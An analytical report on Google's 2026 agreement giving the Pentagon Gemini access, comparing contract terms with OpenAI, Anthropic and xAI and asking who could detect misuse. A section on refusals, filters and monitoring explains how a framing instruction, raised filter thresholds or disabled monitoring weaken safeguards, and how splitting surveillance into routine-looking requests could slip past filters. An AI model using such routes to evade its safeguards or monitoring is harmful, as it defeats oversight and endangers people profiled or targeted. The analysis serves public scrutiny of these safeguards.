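Google's withdrawal in February from the Pentagon's $100 million drone swarm contest gives some idea of the limits the company set for itself. The contest sought technology to turn a commander's spoken words, such as "left", into digital instructions for the drones. Google pulled out a few weeks after submitting its proposal, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026).

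The decision to drop out followed an internal ethics review, though Google officially blamed a lack of resources. Several employees who had worked on the bid were disappointed. UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*, which reprints the longer article, quotes a spokesperson saying that Google wanted to focus on projects "where our models are most effective". The spokesperson did not address questions about the ethics review. The order of events suggests that the review mattered but doesn't prove that ethics determined the decision, and both ethical concerns and a lack of resources could have contributed.

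The planned later stages called for "target-related awareness and sharing" and then for "launch to termination". A contestant that began by translating voice commands could therefore have ended up helping to run an attack from start to finish, which makes an ethical objection easy to understand.

A swarm that follows a commander's spoken orders has a human in charge, at least in the early stages, so the restricted-uses clause might well have permitted it. Google therefore seems to have refused work in February that its April contract did not clearly exclude. The Next Web explains this by distinguishing building a weapon from selling access to a general model. A Google spokesperson drew a similar distinction to Bloomberg, emphasizing that the company was providing access to its models rather than developing custom ones for the Pentagon.

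Anthropic entered the same contest while arguing with the Pentagon over limits on the use of its model, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026). The Pentagon did not select it. Anthropic had concluded that its proposal stayed within its prohibition on fully autonomous weapons and would help to develop and test the technology. It was willing to help build a swarm but wanted a firm limit on how the military used its model. Google declined to build one, but then supplied a model that the Pentagon or a contractor could try to connect to a swarm on a classified network.

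## The no-veto clause, the safety settings and rivals' terms

If the Pentagon connected Gemini to a drone swarm, two other clauses in the agreement would limit how Google could respond. The no-veto clause denies Google any say over lawful operational decisions. The safety-settings clause requires it to help loosen or tighten the model's safeguards when the government asks.

### What the no-veto clause rules out

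The Jerusalem Post quotes the agreement as stating that it "does not confer any right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". This clause doesn't cancel any right that Google gets from another clause, and Google doesn't give up legal claims in advance by agreeing to it.

A supplier can hold an enforceable promise about how its product is used without holding a veto over operations. For example, a photographer who licenses a picture for news stories but not for advertising can't decide what goes on a newspaper's front page, but can sue if the picture appears in an advertisement. The word "should" weakens Google's safeguards far more than the missing veto does, although The Decoder gives the missing veto as the reason they carry no legal weight.

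OpenAI accepts much the same division. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in March that "you do not get to make operational decisions", according to Tillipman. But the company says in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it could terminate its contract if the government violated the terms.

The no-veto clause therefore most likely bars Google from blocking or interrupting a lawful operation, but not from claiming a breach afterwards. The Pentagon could reply that a lawsuit over one operation influences the next, which amounts to control. That seems strained, because the same reasoning would defeat almost any limit in a government contract. A court order to stop using Gemini in the middle of an operation, however, plainly would control that operation, though American courts rarely give contractors such orders against the government.

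Keeping the right to claim a breach helps Google very little, however, because "should not be used" probably creates no obligation that the Pentagon could breach. The no-veto clause matters more if Google wants to suspend service. Cloud companies commonly reserve the right to cut off customers who violate their usage policies. If Google cut off Gemini during a lawful operation because it considered the human oversight inadequate, the Pentagon would call that a veto and have a good case unless another part of the agreement allowed suspension.

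The clause also makes it harder for Google to judge what "appropriate" oversight is, because it is an operational decision how many officers review a target list and for how long.

No published part of the agreement specifies who determines whether a decision is "lawful". In practice the government's lawyers decide beforehand, sometimes in opinions that outsiders can't read. The Defense Intelligence Agency, for example, concluded that it needed no warrant to search location data it had bought. Even if Google disagreed, this clause would give it no right to stop the searches while a court considered the question. If a court later ruled against the government, neither the no-veto clause nor the permission for "any lawful government purpose" would cover the searches. Google would then have a much stronger complaint than the "should not" wording could give it, but only after the searches had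 taken place.

Google might also be able to terminate the contract. Tillipman points out that termination withdraws the technology from every use, good or bad, and only after the objectionable use has happened. It may also be slow. She cites a Washington Post report that commanders depended on Claude so heavily that the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready. On 11 September, more than six months after Hegseth had ordered the break, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon was close to finishing the move.

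### How refusals, filters and monitoring work

"Safety settings and filters" could cover several separate mechanisms, and adjusting each has different consequences.

A model learns to refuse requests during training. Developers reward it for declining certain kinds of request, and this tendency becomes part of its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reports that the public version of ChatGPT declined to rank enemy fighters for drone strikes. To remove such a refusal, the supplier normally has to train the model further on examples in which it complies, then deliver the altered version. An easier option for a customer with API access is to place a standing instruction before every request, telling the model that it is assisting authorized military analysts. This often changes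 a model's behavior somewhat, but it doesn't reliably overcome the training.

Filters are separate programs that check a request before it reaches the model, or an answer before it reaches the user. A typical filter scores the text for a category such as dangerous content and blocks anything above a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, raising it to 0.9 would let through much of what the filter used to block, without changing the model. Commercial customers of the Gemini API can already loosen or switch off several filters, including the one for dangerous content. Google does not let them switch off others, such as its protections against child sexual abuse material.

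The military has ordinary reasons to want looser filters. Filters designed for the public could block a bomb-disposal team that needs to ask how a device works, or an analyst who has to translate a death threat.

Monitoring looks for patterns in what users ask and alerts a reviewer, often without blocking anything. In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes how this worked on Claude Gov, Anthropic's model for classified networks. According to his account, which relies partly on unnamed private sources, separate classifiers could refuse a request or flag it for later analysis. Turning such monitoring off would affect only who found out about misuse and would leave the model's answers unchanged, so an ordinary user might never notice.

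Each of these mechanisms is better at catching one of the two restricted uses than the other. The Pentagon could profile millions of Americans by using software to send Gemini one person's purchased location records at a time through the API and ask where that person sleeps, works and worships. Each request would look like routine data processing, and a filter built to spot threats or weapon recipes would probably let it through, so the Pentagon might never need to ask Google to adjust the settings. Monitoring across many requests would have a better chance of revealing the program. A request to choose people to attack is much more likely to trigger a refusal or a filter, so the safety-settings clause probably matters more for targeting than for surveillance.

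### Would Google have to remove a safeguard?

Charlie Bullock, the lawyer who argued that "should not" creates no enforceable obligation, reads the safety-settings clause broadly. Transformer quotes him as writing that the contract "appears to obligate Google" to remove any technical safeguard that keeps the Pentagon from accomplishing a lawful purpose. He reasons that the contract lets the Pentagon use Gemini for any lawful purpose, so a filter that blocks a lawful request denies it a permitted use, which the Pentagon can restore through Google's duty to help adjust the filters.

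The government's policies support him. Hegseth's January memo called for models free from usage constraints that might limit lawful military work. A draft General Services Administration rule for civilian contracts, which Tillipman quotes, would forbid AI systems from refusing requests because of a contractor's "discretionary policies". Officials who think this way would probably see a refusal as a defect for the supplier to fix.

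Anthropic's negotiations suggest another reason the combination matters. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, both sides cared so much about the wording because they believed that an "all lawful use" clause would make it illegal to design a safety system that refused lawful requests, unless the contract named an exception. Mowshowitz does not vouch for this legal theory. If it is correct, Google's restricted-uses clause could be useful even though the Pentagon can probably ignore it, because it would give Google a reason to deliver Gemini with refusals for the named uses. But the Pentagon could then invoke the safety-settings clause and ask Google to remove those refusals.

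Bullock is probably right about filters, because moving a filter's threshold to the top of its scale is an adjustment, even if the filter then blocks nothing. Whether Google must also retrain Gemini to refuse less is much less certain, since few people would call a new version of a model a change of settings. Bullock may still be reading too much into a clause that outsiders know only by paraphrase. Helping with a request does not necessarily mean granting it, and adjusting a safeguard does not ordinarily mean removing it.

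In its defense, Google said in a statement to the Washington Examiner that it was supplying its commercial models, "including on Google infrastructure", on industry-standard terms. If the Pentagon gets the same Gemini as commercial customers, it also gets the model's trained refusals.

How much that is worth depends on the safety-settings clause. If the clause only lets the Pentagon choose among the settings that every API customer has, it is standard, and Bullock's concern is overstated. If officials can request changes that commercial customers cannot get, they are buying a somewhat different product. Google has not said publicly which kind of access the clause gives. Vincent reported in September on early deployments of "military-tuned" models, so the Pentagon does not always want unmodified ones.

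The claim about standard terms is weaker. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) points out that restrictions on use are themselves standard and may exclude particular countries, industries or users such as children. Google's phrase is more accurate if it refers only to AI companies selling to the Pentagon in 2026, because OpenAI and xAI had already accepted lawful-use terms by then. A DeepMind researcher warned Nolan that once such contracts become normal, companies will find it much harder to tighten them for more capable models.

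### The Pentagon's request for "minimal refusal rates"

Contract records that The Intercept published in September 2026 show that the Pentagon wanted OpenAI models that rarely refused requests. One document, labeled "P00003", expands OpenAI's July 2025 contract. Its deliverables include testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", which it defines as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed to an expanded P00003 that day.

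OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the document appeared to be an earlier Pentagon draft, and that OpenAI had rejected the wording and the Pentagon had agreed to remove it. Jacob Bliss, a Pentagon spokesperson, said the phrase did not appear in "any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

The Justice Department attorney handling the case gave conflicting accounts of whether the document was final. The Intercept had requested only final, signed contracts, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. The attorney first confirmed that the document was the executed version, but withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. Some days afterwards, the attorney said that the document was not final and that the correct one would follow at an unspecified date.

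It is plausible that the government released the wrong file. Agencies do make that mistake, and OpenAI would take a considerable risk by issuing so specific a denial if the final contract could contradict it. Bliss's word "active" leaves open the possibility that an earlier signed version contained the phrase, but Evans's claim that OpenAI "never agreed" to it would rule that out. Outsiders can't check either statement against the 27 February contract, which covers classified networks, because the government blacked out all the text under the same heading about Mission Models.

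Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, thinks the phrase probably refers to "little or no safeguards". It might also mean fewer pointless refusals, such as those that would frustrate a bomb-disposal team. Khlaaf also objects, as the Pentagon would, to private companies deciding what guardrails should constrain a state's use of force.

Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon proposed the "minimal refusal rates" wording, so officials wanted a model that seldom refuses, not just contractual permission. This makes Bullock's reading of Google's safety-settings clause more plausible as a prediction of what officials would ask for. OpenAI says it rejected a general commitment to minimal refusals. Google reportedly accepted a duty to help adjust its safety settings on request, which might give the Pentagon much the same result one request at a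 time. But there is no public evidence that the Pentagon proposed the "minimal refusal rates" wording to Google.

### Four suppliers compared

The evidence on the four companies is uneven. OpenAI published selected wording itself, while Google's comes from a leak. The court record and thezvi are the main sources for Anthropic's last proposals. There is very little on xAI, although a defense official confirmed to Axios that the company had signed an agreement and accepted "all lawful use" (*Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems*, 2026).

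| | Verb | Link to existing law | Control of safety systems | Staff on site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, proposed bans | Prohibition; exact wording unpublished | Would have forbidden some lawful uses | Under negotiation | Under negotiation; engineers had assisted with earlier deployments |
| OpenAI, 28 February | "will not" for weapons; "shall not" for unconstrained monitoring | Close: both limits refer to existing law or policy | OpenAI claims "full discretion" | Cleared engineers, with safety researchers "in the loop" |
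| OpenAI, additions of 2 March | "shall not be intentionally used" | "Consistent with applicable laws", but also covers purchased personal data | No change announced | No change announced |
| xAI | Unknown | "All lawful use" | Unknown | Unknown |
| Google, signed | "should not be used for" | Any lawful purpose allowed; the restricted-uses clause cites no law | Must help adjust settings at the government's request | None reported |

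Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon stalled partly over the word "appropriate", which Google included in its own proposed clause. According to thezvi, the Pentagon offered to ensure appropriate human oversight and to keep the ability to override or disable the system "as appropriate". Anthropic's lawyers thought the qualifier would let officials decide that no override was appropriate. Such a decision can be sensible, since an enemy might learn to use the override.

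Mowshowitz also reports that the Pentagon eventually offered to drop most uses of "as appropriate" but insisted on being able to analyze large amounts of third-party and public data on Americans. If his sources are right, surveillance was the harder issue. The language OpenAI announced on 2 March is therefore surprising, because it forbids deliberate tracking of Americans through purchased data. Perhaps the Pentagon trusted OpenAI more, or its lawyers thought the language would allow most of what they wanted.

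xAI's terms can't support much of a comparison. Altman predicted that at least one competitor, presumably xAI, would in effect tell the Pentagon "We'll do whatever you want", as Tillipman reports. He was speaking to his own staff about a rival.

### Did Google ask for OpenAI's deal?

Google could have asked for the same terms as OpenAI. OpenAI had urged the Pentagon "to offer these same terms to all AI companies", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, had also spoken of giving every supplier identical terms. In the proposal that The Information described in April, Google accepted the same general standard as OpenAI and addressed the same two subjects.

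Beyond that, Google's proposal was quite different, especially on weapons. Under OpenAI's contract, its system "will not be used to independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Since the Pentagon's own directive leaves the required level of human judgment open, a Pentagon lawyer could conclude that OpenAI's sentence forbids almost nothing. Google's proposal required appropriate human oversight and control whether or not another rule did, and it expressly included targeting. With the wording "shall not", it would have restricted the Pentagon more than OpenAI's sentence does.

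OpenAI's March additions on surveillance were more detailed than anything reported about Google's request. The April article mentions no wording from Google about purchased data and nothing about who would run the safety systems. The claim that Google's proposal mirrored OpenAI's deal is therefore true of the subjects covered and the general standard, but not of the specific limits.

### Are Google's signed terms looser?

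Most commentators think Google's contract is weaker than its rivals'. Axios called it more permissive than those of companies like OpenAI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a research professor at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, told Nolan that on the available evidence it appeared "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's.

They are right about surveillance, although OpenAI's language has many gaps. Tillipman notes that the word "intentionally" might allow a broader task to produce information about particular Americans incidentally. The phrase "consistent with applicable laws" might also make the whole ban depend on how the government reads those laws.

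Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, went further and imagined how an "evil" Pentagon lawyer would get around the text. In his analysis, which thezvi reproduces, the lawyer would argue that "surveillance" has the narrow meaning used in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which OpenAI's clause cites, so studying purchased data isn't surveillance. "Tracking" and "monitoring" are harder to get around, but both suggest something that continues over time. A single search for everyone who visited a certain mosque in Tulsa and booked a trip to New York would arguably be neither. The lawyer would also point to the odd phrase "the Department understands", which sounds weaker than a plain prohibition.

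Even so, Carson considered the additions an improvement if the Pentagon applied them in good faith, because they restrict the use of commercial data more than current law does. The Pentagon would need an argument like Carson's to run such searches on OpenAI's system, but under Google's clause it would only need to point out that "should not" isn't a prohibition.

OpenAI also says the Pentagon affirmed that defense intelligence agencies such as the NSA would not use its services without a new agreement. The contract language OpenAI quotes contains no such exclusion, and The Intercept (2026) criticized the company's "muddled messaging". If the exclusion is real, it is important because the NSA stores so many communications. No report of Google's terms mentions anything similar.

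On weapons, it goes too far to call Google's terms "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's. Google's clause covers target selection and doesn't depend on another rule requiring human control, but its wording is only "should not". OpenAI's wording is "will not", but its clause may prohibit very little. OpenAI relies more on its promise to run its models only in the cloud, and never on "edge" devices such as the computer inside a drone. That promise matters less than it may seem, because a cloud model can still pick a target and send the coordinates to a weapon, and a DeepMind researcher told Nolan that models like Gemini are currently too large and slow to run on a drone anyway. thezvi reports that Anthropic saw no benefit in such a promise because it expected any deployment of this kind to be in the cloud.

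Control of the safety systems may be the biggest difference between Google's deal and OpenAI's. In *What Rights Do AI Companies Have in Government Contracts?*, Tillipman argues that OpenAI's control over its cloud and safeguards might constrain the Pentagon more in practice than the bans Anthropic wanted. A filter can stop a request immediately, but a contract claim may take years. If the reported terms are accurate, OpenAI can refuse to loosen its filters, while Google has to help loosen its own.

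But the phrase "full discretion" comes from OpenAI's description of the deal, not from the contract language it quotes. Tillipman asks which would prevail if OpenAI's safeguards blocked a lawful use, and the published text doesn't settle it. Altman told his staff he hoped that good models would encourage the government to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them", which suggests that OpenAI has no firm contractual right to refuse.

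OpenAI's on-site staff may also be less of a safeguard than the company suggests. OpenAI says cleared safety researchers will be "in the loop". The contract document that The Intercept obtained provides for company engineers to help government employees set up and use the system, in places that can include combatant commands. These engineers might notice misuse, but the wording quoted from the document doesn't make it their job to look for it.

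Google's terms thus appear clearly looser on surveillance, probably looser on safety settings and about as permissive on weapons. Bullock cautioned in Nolan's article that only a small part of OpenAI's contract was public and that other provisions might undermine its assurances. The later release did little to settle this, because the government blacked out the "System Oversight" section, which might well contain any right OpenAI has to control its safeguards.

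## Who could detect or stop a prohibited use

Google would probably not find out if the Pentagon used Gemini for domestic mass surveillance or in an autonomous weapon. This section calls these uses "prohibited" for convenience, but the phrase "should not be used" probably does not legally prohibit them. The restricted-uses clause could still have some effect if Google or anyone else could notice such a use and press the Pentagon to stop.

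### What Google can see on a classified network

When a business uses Gemini through Google's ordinary cloud, its requests go to Google's computers, where Google can run software that looks for abuse. Classified hardware is kept separate from the internet. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) mentions that the Google equipment authorized for secret data includes an "air-gapped" appliance, which has no connection to outside networks. Requests and answers stay on the Pentagon's systems. Judge Lin found the same about Claude in Anthropic's lawsuit.

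If Google's own cleared staff run the machines, they might see how many requests arrive and how heavily the chips are used. They could tell little from those figures about what Gemini is being used for, because a surge in traffic looks much the same whether it is translating captured documents or profiling Americans. They could learn far more from the text of the requests. The Pentagon may well log that text, but the logs would be classified government records, and Google's engineers would need permission and a work-related reason to read them.

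An engineer who read something alarming could not freely tell Google's management, because passing classified information to someone who lacks a clearance or a need to know it can be a crime. The engineer could take the matter to the Pentagon's inspector general, but Google might never hear of it.

Google's deal provides API access, so many requests could also reach Gemini through contractors' software rather than directly from the user. Tillipman points out that when a model reaches the military through an integrator (a contractor that combines several companies' products), the rights and restrictions may be spread over several contracts. In that case, the developer's own agreement may not fully determine how the model is used.

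Even complete logs would not answer most questions about weapons. If an officer spends two seconds approving each target on a list, Gemini's logs would contain the list, but the officer would probably give the approvals in another program or over a radio. Google therefore could not tell from its own product whether the human oversight was appropriate. Surveillance would be easier to recognize because the profiles would appear in the requests and answers.

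No published account mentions a right for Google to monitor or audit the Pentagon's use of Gemini. In federal contracting, audit rights usually let the government inspect the supplier's records. OpenAI says its arrangement lets it run and update classifiers, programs that sort requests by type, and independently verify that nobody crosses its red lines. That would put OpenAI in a much stronger position than anything reported about Google, though Google's unpublished amendment could contain similar terms.

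A supplier might get some assurance without reading secrets. The two sides could appoint a cleared auditor to sample the logs and tell the company only whether the use stayed within the agreement. Turner's framework included a neutral auditor for weapons work. The Pentagon could object that even a bare "no" from the auditor would reveal something about its operations.

### The employees' letter and Google's answer

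In a letter to Sundar Pichai on 27 April 2026, more than 600 Google employees argued for staying out of classified work altogether, because harmful uses of their models could otherwise take place without their knowing or being able to prevent them. About a week later, a DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the letter had around a thousand signatures but that some colleagues had never heard of it. More than 100 employees had earlier urged chief scientist Jeff Dean to refuse any military deal that crossed basic limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to Transformer.

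If the letter's argument is sound, it applies to much more than AI. Companies that build military aircraft don't see the mission orders either, and few people think they should refuse to sell aircraft for that reason. The employees' best reply is that an aircraft's design limits what anyone can do with it, so its builders have a fair idea of how it will be used. People who improve Gemini's ability to summarize documents can't tell from their own work whether the documents will be maintenance manuals or files on protesters.

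Management's answer was mostly about the kind of customer Google wanted to serve. It told staff in a memo that the company "proudly" works with the US military. In a note of 27 April, which Google placed in the middle of a routine internal newsletter, Kent Walker supported what he called the field's consensus on "lawful use of AI". Alex Turner's *Why I left Google DeepMind* records Demis Hassabis insisting that the company's AI principles "haven't changed", which is hard to reconcile with Google's decision in 2025 to remove its pledge on weapons and surveillance.

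According to EconoTimes, Google gave the BBC a more specific defense in October, saying that it reviews public-sector contracts against its acceptable-use policies and AI principles, and that employees have channels for raising concerns. The principles call for human oversight, testing, safeguards, and alignment with international law and human rights.

This doesn't answer the point about visibility. Before signing, Google can review what a customer says it wants, but not what the customer does a year later. Employees also can't raise concerns about a use they have never heard of. Andreas Kirsch, who resigned from DeepMind that month, told the BBC that Google's governance and oversight were not meaningful or sufficient for military and classified deployment. Google may have arrangements it can't describe because they are secret, such as cleared staff who review how the Pentagon uses Gemini.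 It could probably have told employees that such arrangements existed without revealing anything sensitive.

### What Google could do if it found out

If a newspaper revealed a prohibited use, or an official admitted one, and Google wanted money, it would probably sue in the US Court of Federal Claims, which hears most contract claims against the government under the Tucker Act. Under an ordinary FAR contract, Google would first submit its claim to the Pentagon's contracting officer. If the officer rejected it, Google could appeal to a specialist board within 90 days or sue within 12 months.

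Google would find it even harder to get a court order stopping the use. Federal district courts can order agencies to obey the law, but they generally decline when the claim is essentially contractual. Under the D.C. Circuit's decision in *Megapulse v. Lewis* (1982), whether a claim is contractual depends on the source of the company's right and the relief it seeks. A request to enforce a promise in Google's agreement would almost certainly count as contractual, so even if Google had secured "shall not", it could expect compensation at most. It would have a better chance of an order if it could show that the Pentagon had violated a statute or the company's constitutional rights, as Anthropic did in California.

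Secrecy could defeat a claim for money as well. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), the Navy had canceled a stealth aircraft, and the companies building it argued in their defense that the government had withheld what it knew about stealth technology. The Supreme Court held that judges could not decide this defense without exposing state secrets, so it left both sides where they were when the lawsuit began. Google would have to prove what the Pentagon had done with Gemini on a classified network. If the government persuaded a judge that this information was a state secret, Google might lose without a ruling on the merits of its claim.

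Google's agreement is probably an other transaction agreement, which may replace the FAR's claims process with its own. These agreements often send disputes to a senior agency official, which is quick but leaves the decision with one of the parties. They may also omit the supplier's usual duty to keep working during a dispute. Ordinary contract law lets one side stop performing if the other commits a serious breach, so without that duty Google could be freer to suspend service than it would be under a FAR contract. But Google would need to show a breach, and a use that the agreement says only "should not" happen probably isn't one. Google would also have to overcome the no-veto clause.

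The most useful protection for Google would be a right to end the agreement on notice, without giving a reason. FAR contracts routinely give this right to the government but not to the supplier, while an other transaction agreement can give it to both. Google could then withdraw Gemini in response to a news report, without having to prove a violation or argue over the contract's wording. This would be more useful to Google than the entire restricted-uses clause. No published account of the agreement mentions such a right.

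Failing that, Google can wait for the agreement to end. The April deal probably amended the July 2025 award, in which case it runs until 14 July 2027. Under certain conditions, federal law lets the Pentagon follow a successful prototype with a production contract without a new competition. The next agreement could therefore be much larger, and Google could refuse it or ask for stricter wording before signing.

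According to Transformer, Palantir and other contractors took over Project Maven after Google gave it up, and Anthropic later joined them. Google can end its part in a use it dislikes by declining to renew its contract, but the Pentagon can continue with another supplier. Replacing Google would be easier than it was in 2018 because OpenAI and xAI already have agreements for classified networks.

### Inspectors and courts

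Some people outside Google have far better access than the company does. The Pentagon's inspector general can examine classified records, and department rules require intelligence staff to report activities that may be unlawful or contrary to policy. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, can also investigate. Prototype agreements worth more than $5 million generally must give the GAO access to the company's records.

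These officials mainly check whether the Pentagon has followed the law and its own policies. A lawful program that profiles Americans from purchased data could pass their inspection even though Google and the Pentagon had said in their agreement that it should not happen. An inspector might mention the clause in a report but would have little reason to treat it as a rule the Pentagon had broken.

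Members of the public would struggle to challenge a prohibited use in court. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge by lawyers, journalists and human rights groups to surveillance under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, because they could not show that the government had intercepted their messages or was certain to do so. People generally can't show this when the program is secret.

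Americans whose records Gemini had analyzed could not easily sue to enforce Google's contract. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let public health clinics enforce drug-price agreements between manufacturers and the government, although the agreements existed to lower the prices the clinics paid. The Americans would have a weaker claim than the clinics, since nothing suggests that Google and the Pentagon meant to give them any rights.

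### Senator Warren's letter

Congress is better placed than the public to ask about these contracts, but it has not learned much. On 6 July 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren, who sits on the Senate Armed Services Committee, wrote to Pete Hegseth about the eight classified agreements announced on 1 May. She complained that the Pentagon had disclosed nothing substantive about them except that they permit "lawful operational use", despite earlier requests, including her own of 23 March. She wrote that the department had offered only numbers as evidence that its adoption of AI was succeeding, such as more than 1.3 million employees generating tens of millions of prompts.

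Warren asked for the full text of each agreement, "including any modifications proposed during the negotiation processes". Those modifications could show whether Google first asked for a firm prohibition and then gave way, which is unclear from the leaked terms. She also asked whether all eight companies had identical terms, and whether the Pentagon had offered any of them narrower language that it had not offered Anthropic. If it had, its objection to Anthropic's limits was less a matter of principle than officials claimed.

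Warren also asked whether the military uses AI to analyze bulk data about Americans or to select them as surveillance targets, whether the agreements allow "incidental, non-targeted surveillance", and how officials validate AI-generated targeting information. The public would learn more about Gemini's use from truthful answers than from the contract, which shows only what the parties allowed.

She set a deadline of 20 July and asked for answers to be unclassified as far as possible. The text of Google's amendment has not become public since. A single senator cannot compel an answer, but a committee can issue a subpoena, and Congress can withhold money or write conditions into law.

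### The defense bill for 2027

A statute would be broader than Google's clause. Tillipman notes that a contract binds only the parties that signed it, while a law would apply whichever company's model the Pentagon used. New limits would most naturally go in the annual National Defense Authorization Act, which sets military policy. The fiscal 2026 version already contained nearly two dozen AI provisions, according to the Institute for Law & AI. One requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way to assess the models it uses, and another sets up a committee of senior officials to make policy on advanced AI, but both leave the checking to the Pentagon.

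The Senate committee's draft for fiscal 2027 goes further on weapons. It would require records of target selection, which an investigator could examine after a bad strike. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would also create a repository of system failures, unintended behavior and near misses, and would forbid using AI or autonomy in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to check that these systems work in realistic conditions, although the administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

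The House Armed Services Committee's draft similarly included an AI incident and vulnerability reporting program, and MeriTalk lists incident reporting among the technology provisions of the bill that passed the House. Such reporting would help catch a targeting system that misidentifies a school as a barracks. It would help much less with a surveillance program that works as intended, because there would be no failure to report. The draft's proposed ban on using AI to monitor or profile people in the United States would matter more in that case, but someone would still have to discover the violation.

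The bill's progress has depended largely on other disputes. On 14 July a Senate motion to begin debate failed, with 50 votes in favour and 46 against, because it needed 60 to pass. Democrats had objected to the war in Iran and to the bill's overall cost. The House passed its own bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. House leaders arranged to attach it to the SAVE America Act, which would tighten voter identification rules but lacked the votes to pass the Senate (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Trump had said he would sign no other legislation until that act reached him.

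The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) lists the two bills as H.R. 8800 and S. 4784. Both chambers must approve the same text before the president can sign it. No such text appears to have become law by early December. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January, when the next Congress begins, will lapse.

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, told Axios that he was pressing for more openness about the companies' dealings with the Pentagon and for better testing before deployment. Openness would be the easier reform for the Pentagon, because it could publish what a contract allows it to do with Gemini without revealing what it is doing.

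### Whether publicity and staff pressure could give the clause force

A clause can influence people even if no court would enforce it. If a newspaper reported that the Pentagon was using Gemini to profile millions of Americans, officials would have to explain why they were doing something they had agreed should not be done. Members of Congress would quote the clause at hearings, and Google could cite it in asking for an explanation. Without the clause, the Pentagon could answer that its supplier had agreed to every lawful use and raised no objection to this one.

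OpenAI's experience shows that pressure can change a Pentagon contract quickly. Its 27 February deal led to an open letter from hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees and a customer boycott that helped make Claude the most popular app in Apple's store. On 2 March, OpenAI announced stricter wording on surveillance. Tillipman attributes the change to this backlash rather than to any formal legal review. She considers such pressure a poor way to make rules for the military, but it produced wording that OpenAI had not obtained in its first negotiation.

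Google has faced protests since April, but no change to its contract has become public. Turner's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* describes a campaign that began in January over Google's cloud sales to the Department of Homeland Security and later broadened to the Pentagon. Nolan's *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (May 2026) reports a bid to form what would be the first union at a leading AI laboratory. Even if the bid succeeds, Google would not have to negotiate with the union about its customers, because Britain's compulsory recognition procedure covers only bargaining over pay, hours and holidays.

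In June a Google director named Mayrhofer resigned, calling the decision "unavoidable", according to *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* (Collins, 2026). In a farewell letter quoted in *A Google Director Quit Over the Company's Pentagon AI Deal* (2026), Mayrhofer complained that top management was simply deciding such matters and that "none of this is being debated or communicated within the company".

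Kirsch and another DeepMind employee, research engineer Sofia Liguori, left in October. Liguori had joined in 2023 to work on routing electricity more efficiently through power grids. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she stopped work just after the April deal, using sick leave and holiday, and finalized her resignation in October. The BBC reported that other staff had left or were preparing to leave, but did not say how many.

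Better contract wording would not have kept all of these people at Google. Mayrhofer, whose letter included the words "I am a pacifist", would presumably object to helping the military even if the contract used a strict "shall not". Liguori also objected to Google's work for Israel's military, and told colleagues that racing to deploy AI agents in present conditions would "definitely be a net evil". Kirsch complained about weak oversight, which is the objection Google could most plausibly have met by negotiating harder. The resignations are therefore good evidence of anger at Google's military work, but that anger was only partly about this clause.

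OpenAI was also easier to pressure. Many of its customers could switch to Claude in a few minutes, while Google makes money from search, email, phones and office software, which are much harder to abandon. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge researcher who judged Google's terms weaker than OpenAI's, told Nolan that Google's deal had not attracted the same public discussion. Google employees also had reason to be careful. In 2024 the company fired more than two dozen people after protests against Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with Israel, and layoffs across the industry have since made losing a job riskier.

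Informal pressure also depends on somebody finding out. The public learned the terms of Google's contract because one person leaked them, probably at the risk of a job, but someone who leaked a classified surveillance program could go to prison. Such leaks do happen, and the press learned during the Iran campaign that Claude was proposing targets there. But a clause that can be enforced only through public exposure does nothing about a program that stays secret, and officials would try especially hard to keep domestic surveillance secret.

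The clause might affect decisions inside the Pentagon if lawyers there read "should not" as a reason to ask for a senior official's approval before starting a borderline project. But the lawyers would have to know about the project. An analyst using Gemini on a classified network is unlikely to have read Google's contract, and no report suggests that the Pentagon has copied the clause into its instructions for users.

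Staff pressure may matter most when the agreement comes up for renewal, which could be in July 2027. By then, Google will know how much of its public sector revenue depends on the Pentagon, and may know more about how the military has used Gemini. Employees will be able to ask specifically for "shall not" in the next contract, but Turner, Mayrhofer, Kirsch and Liguori will no longer be among them.
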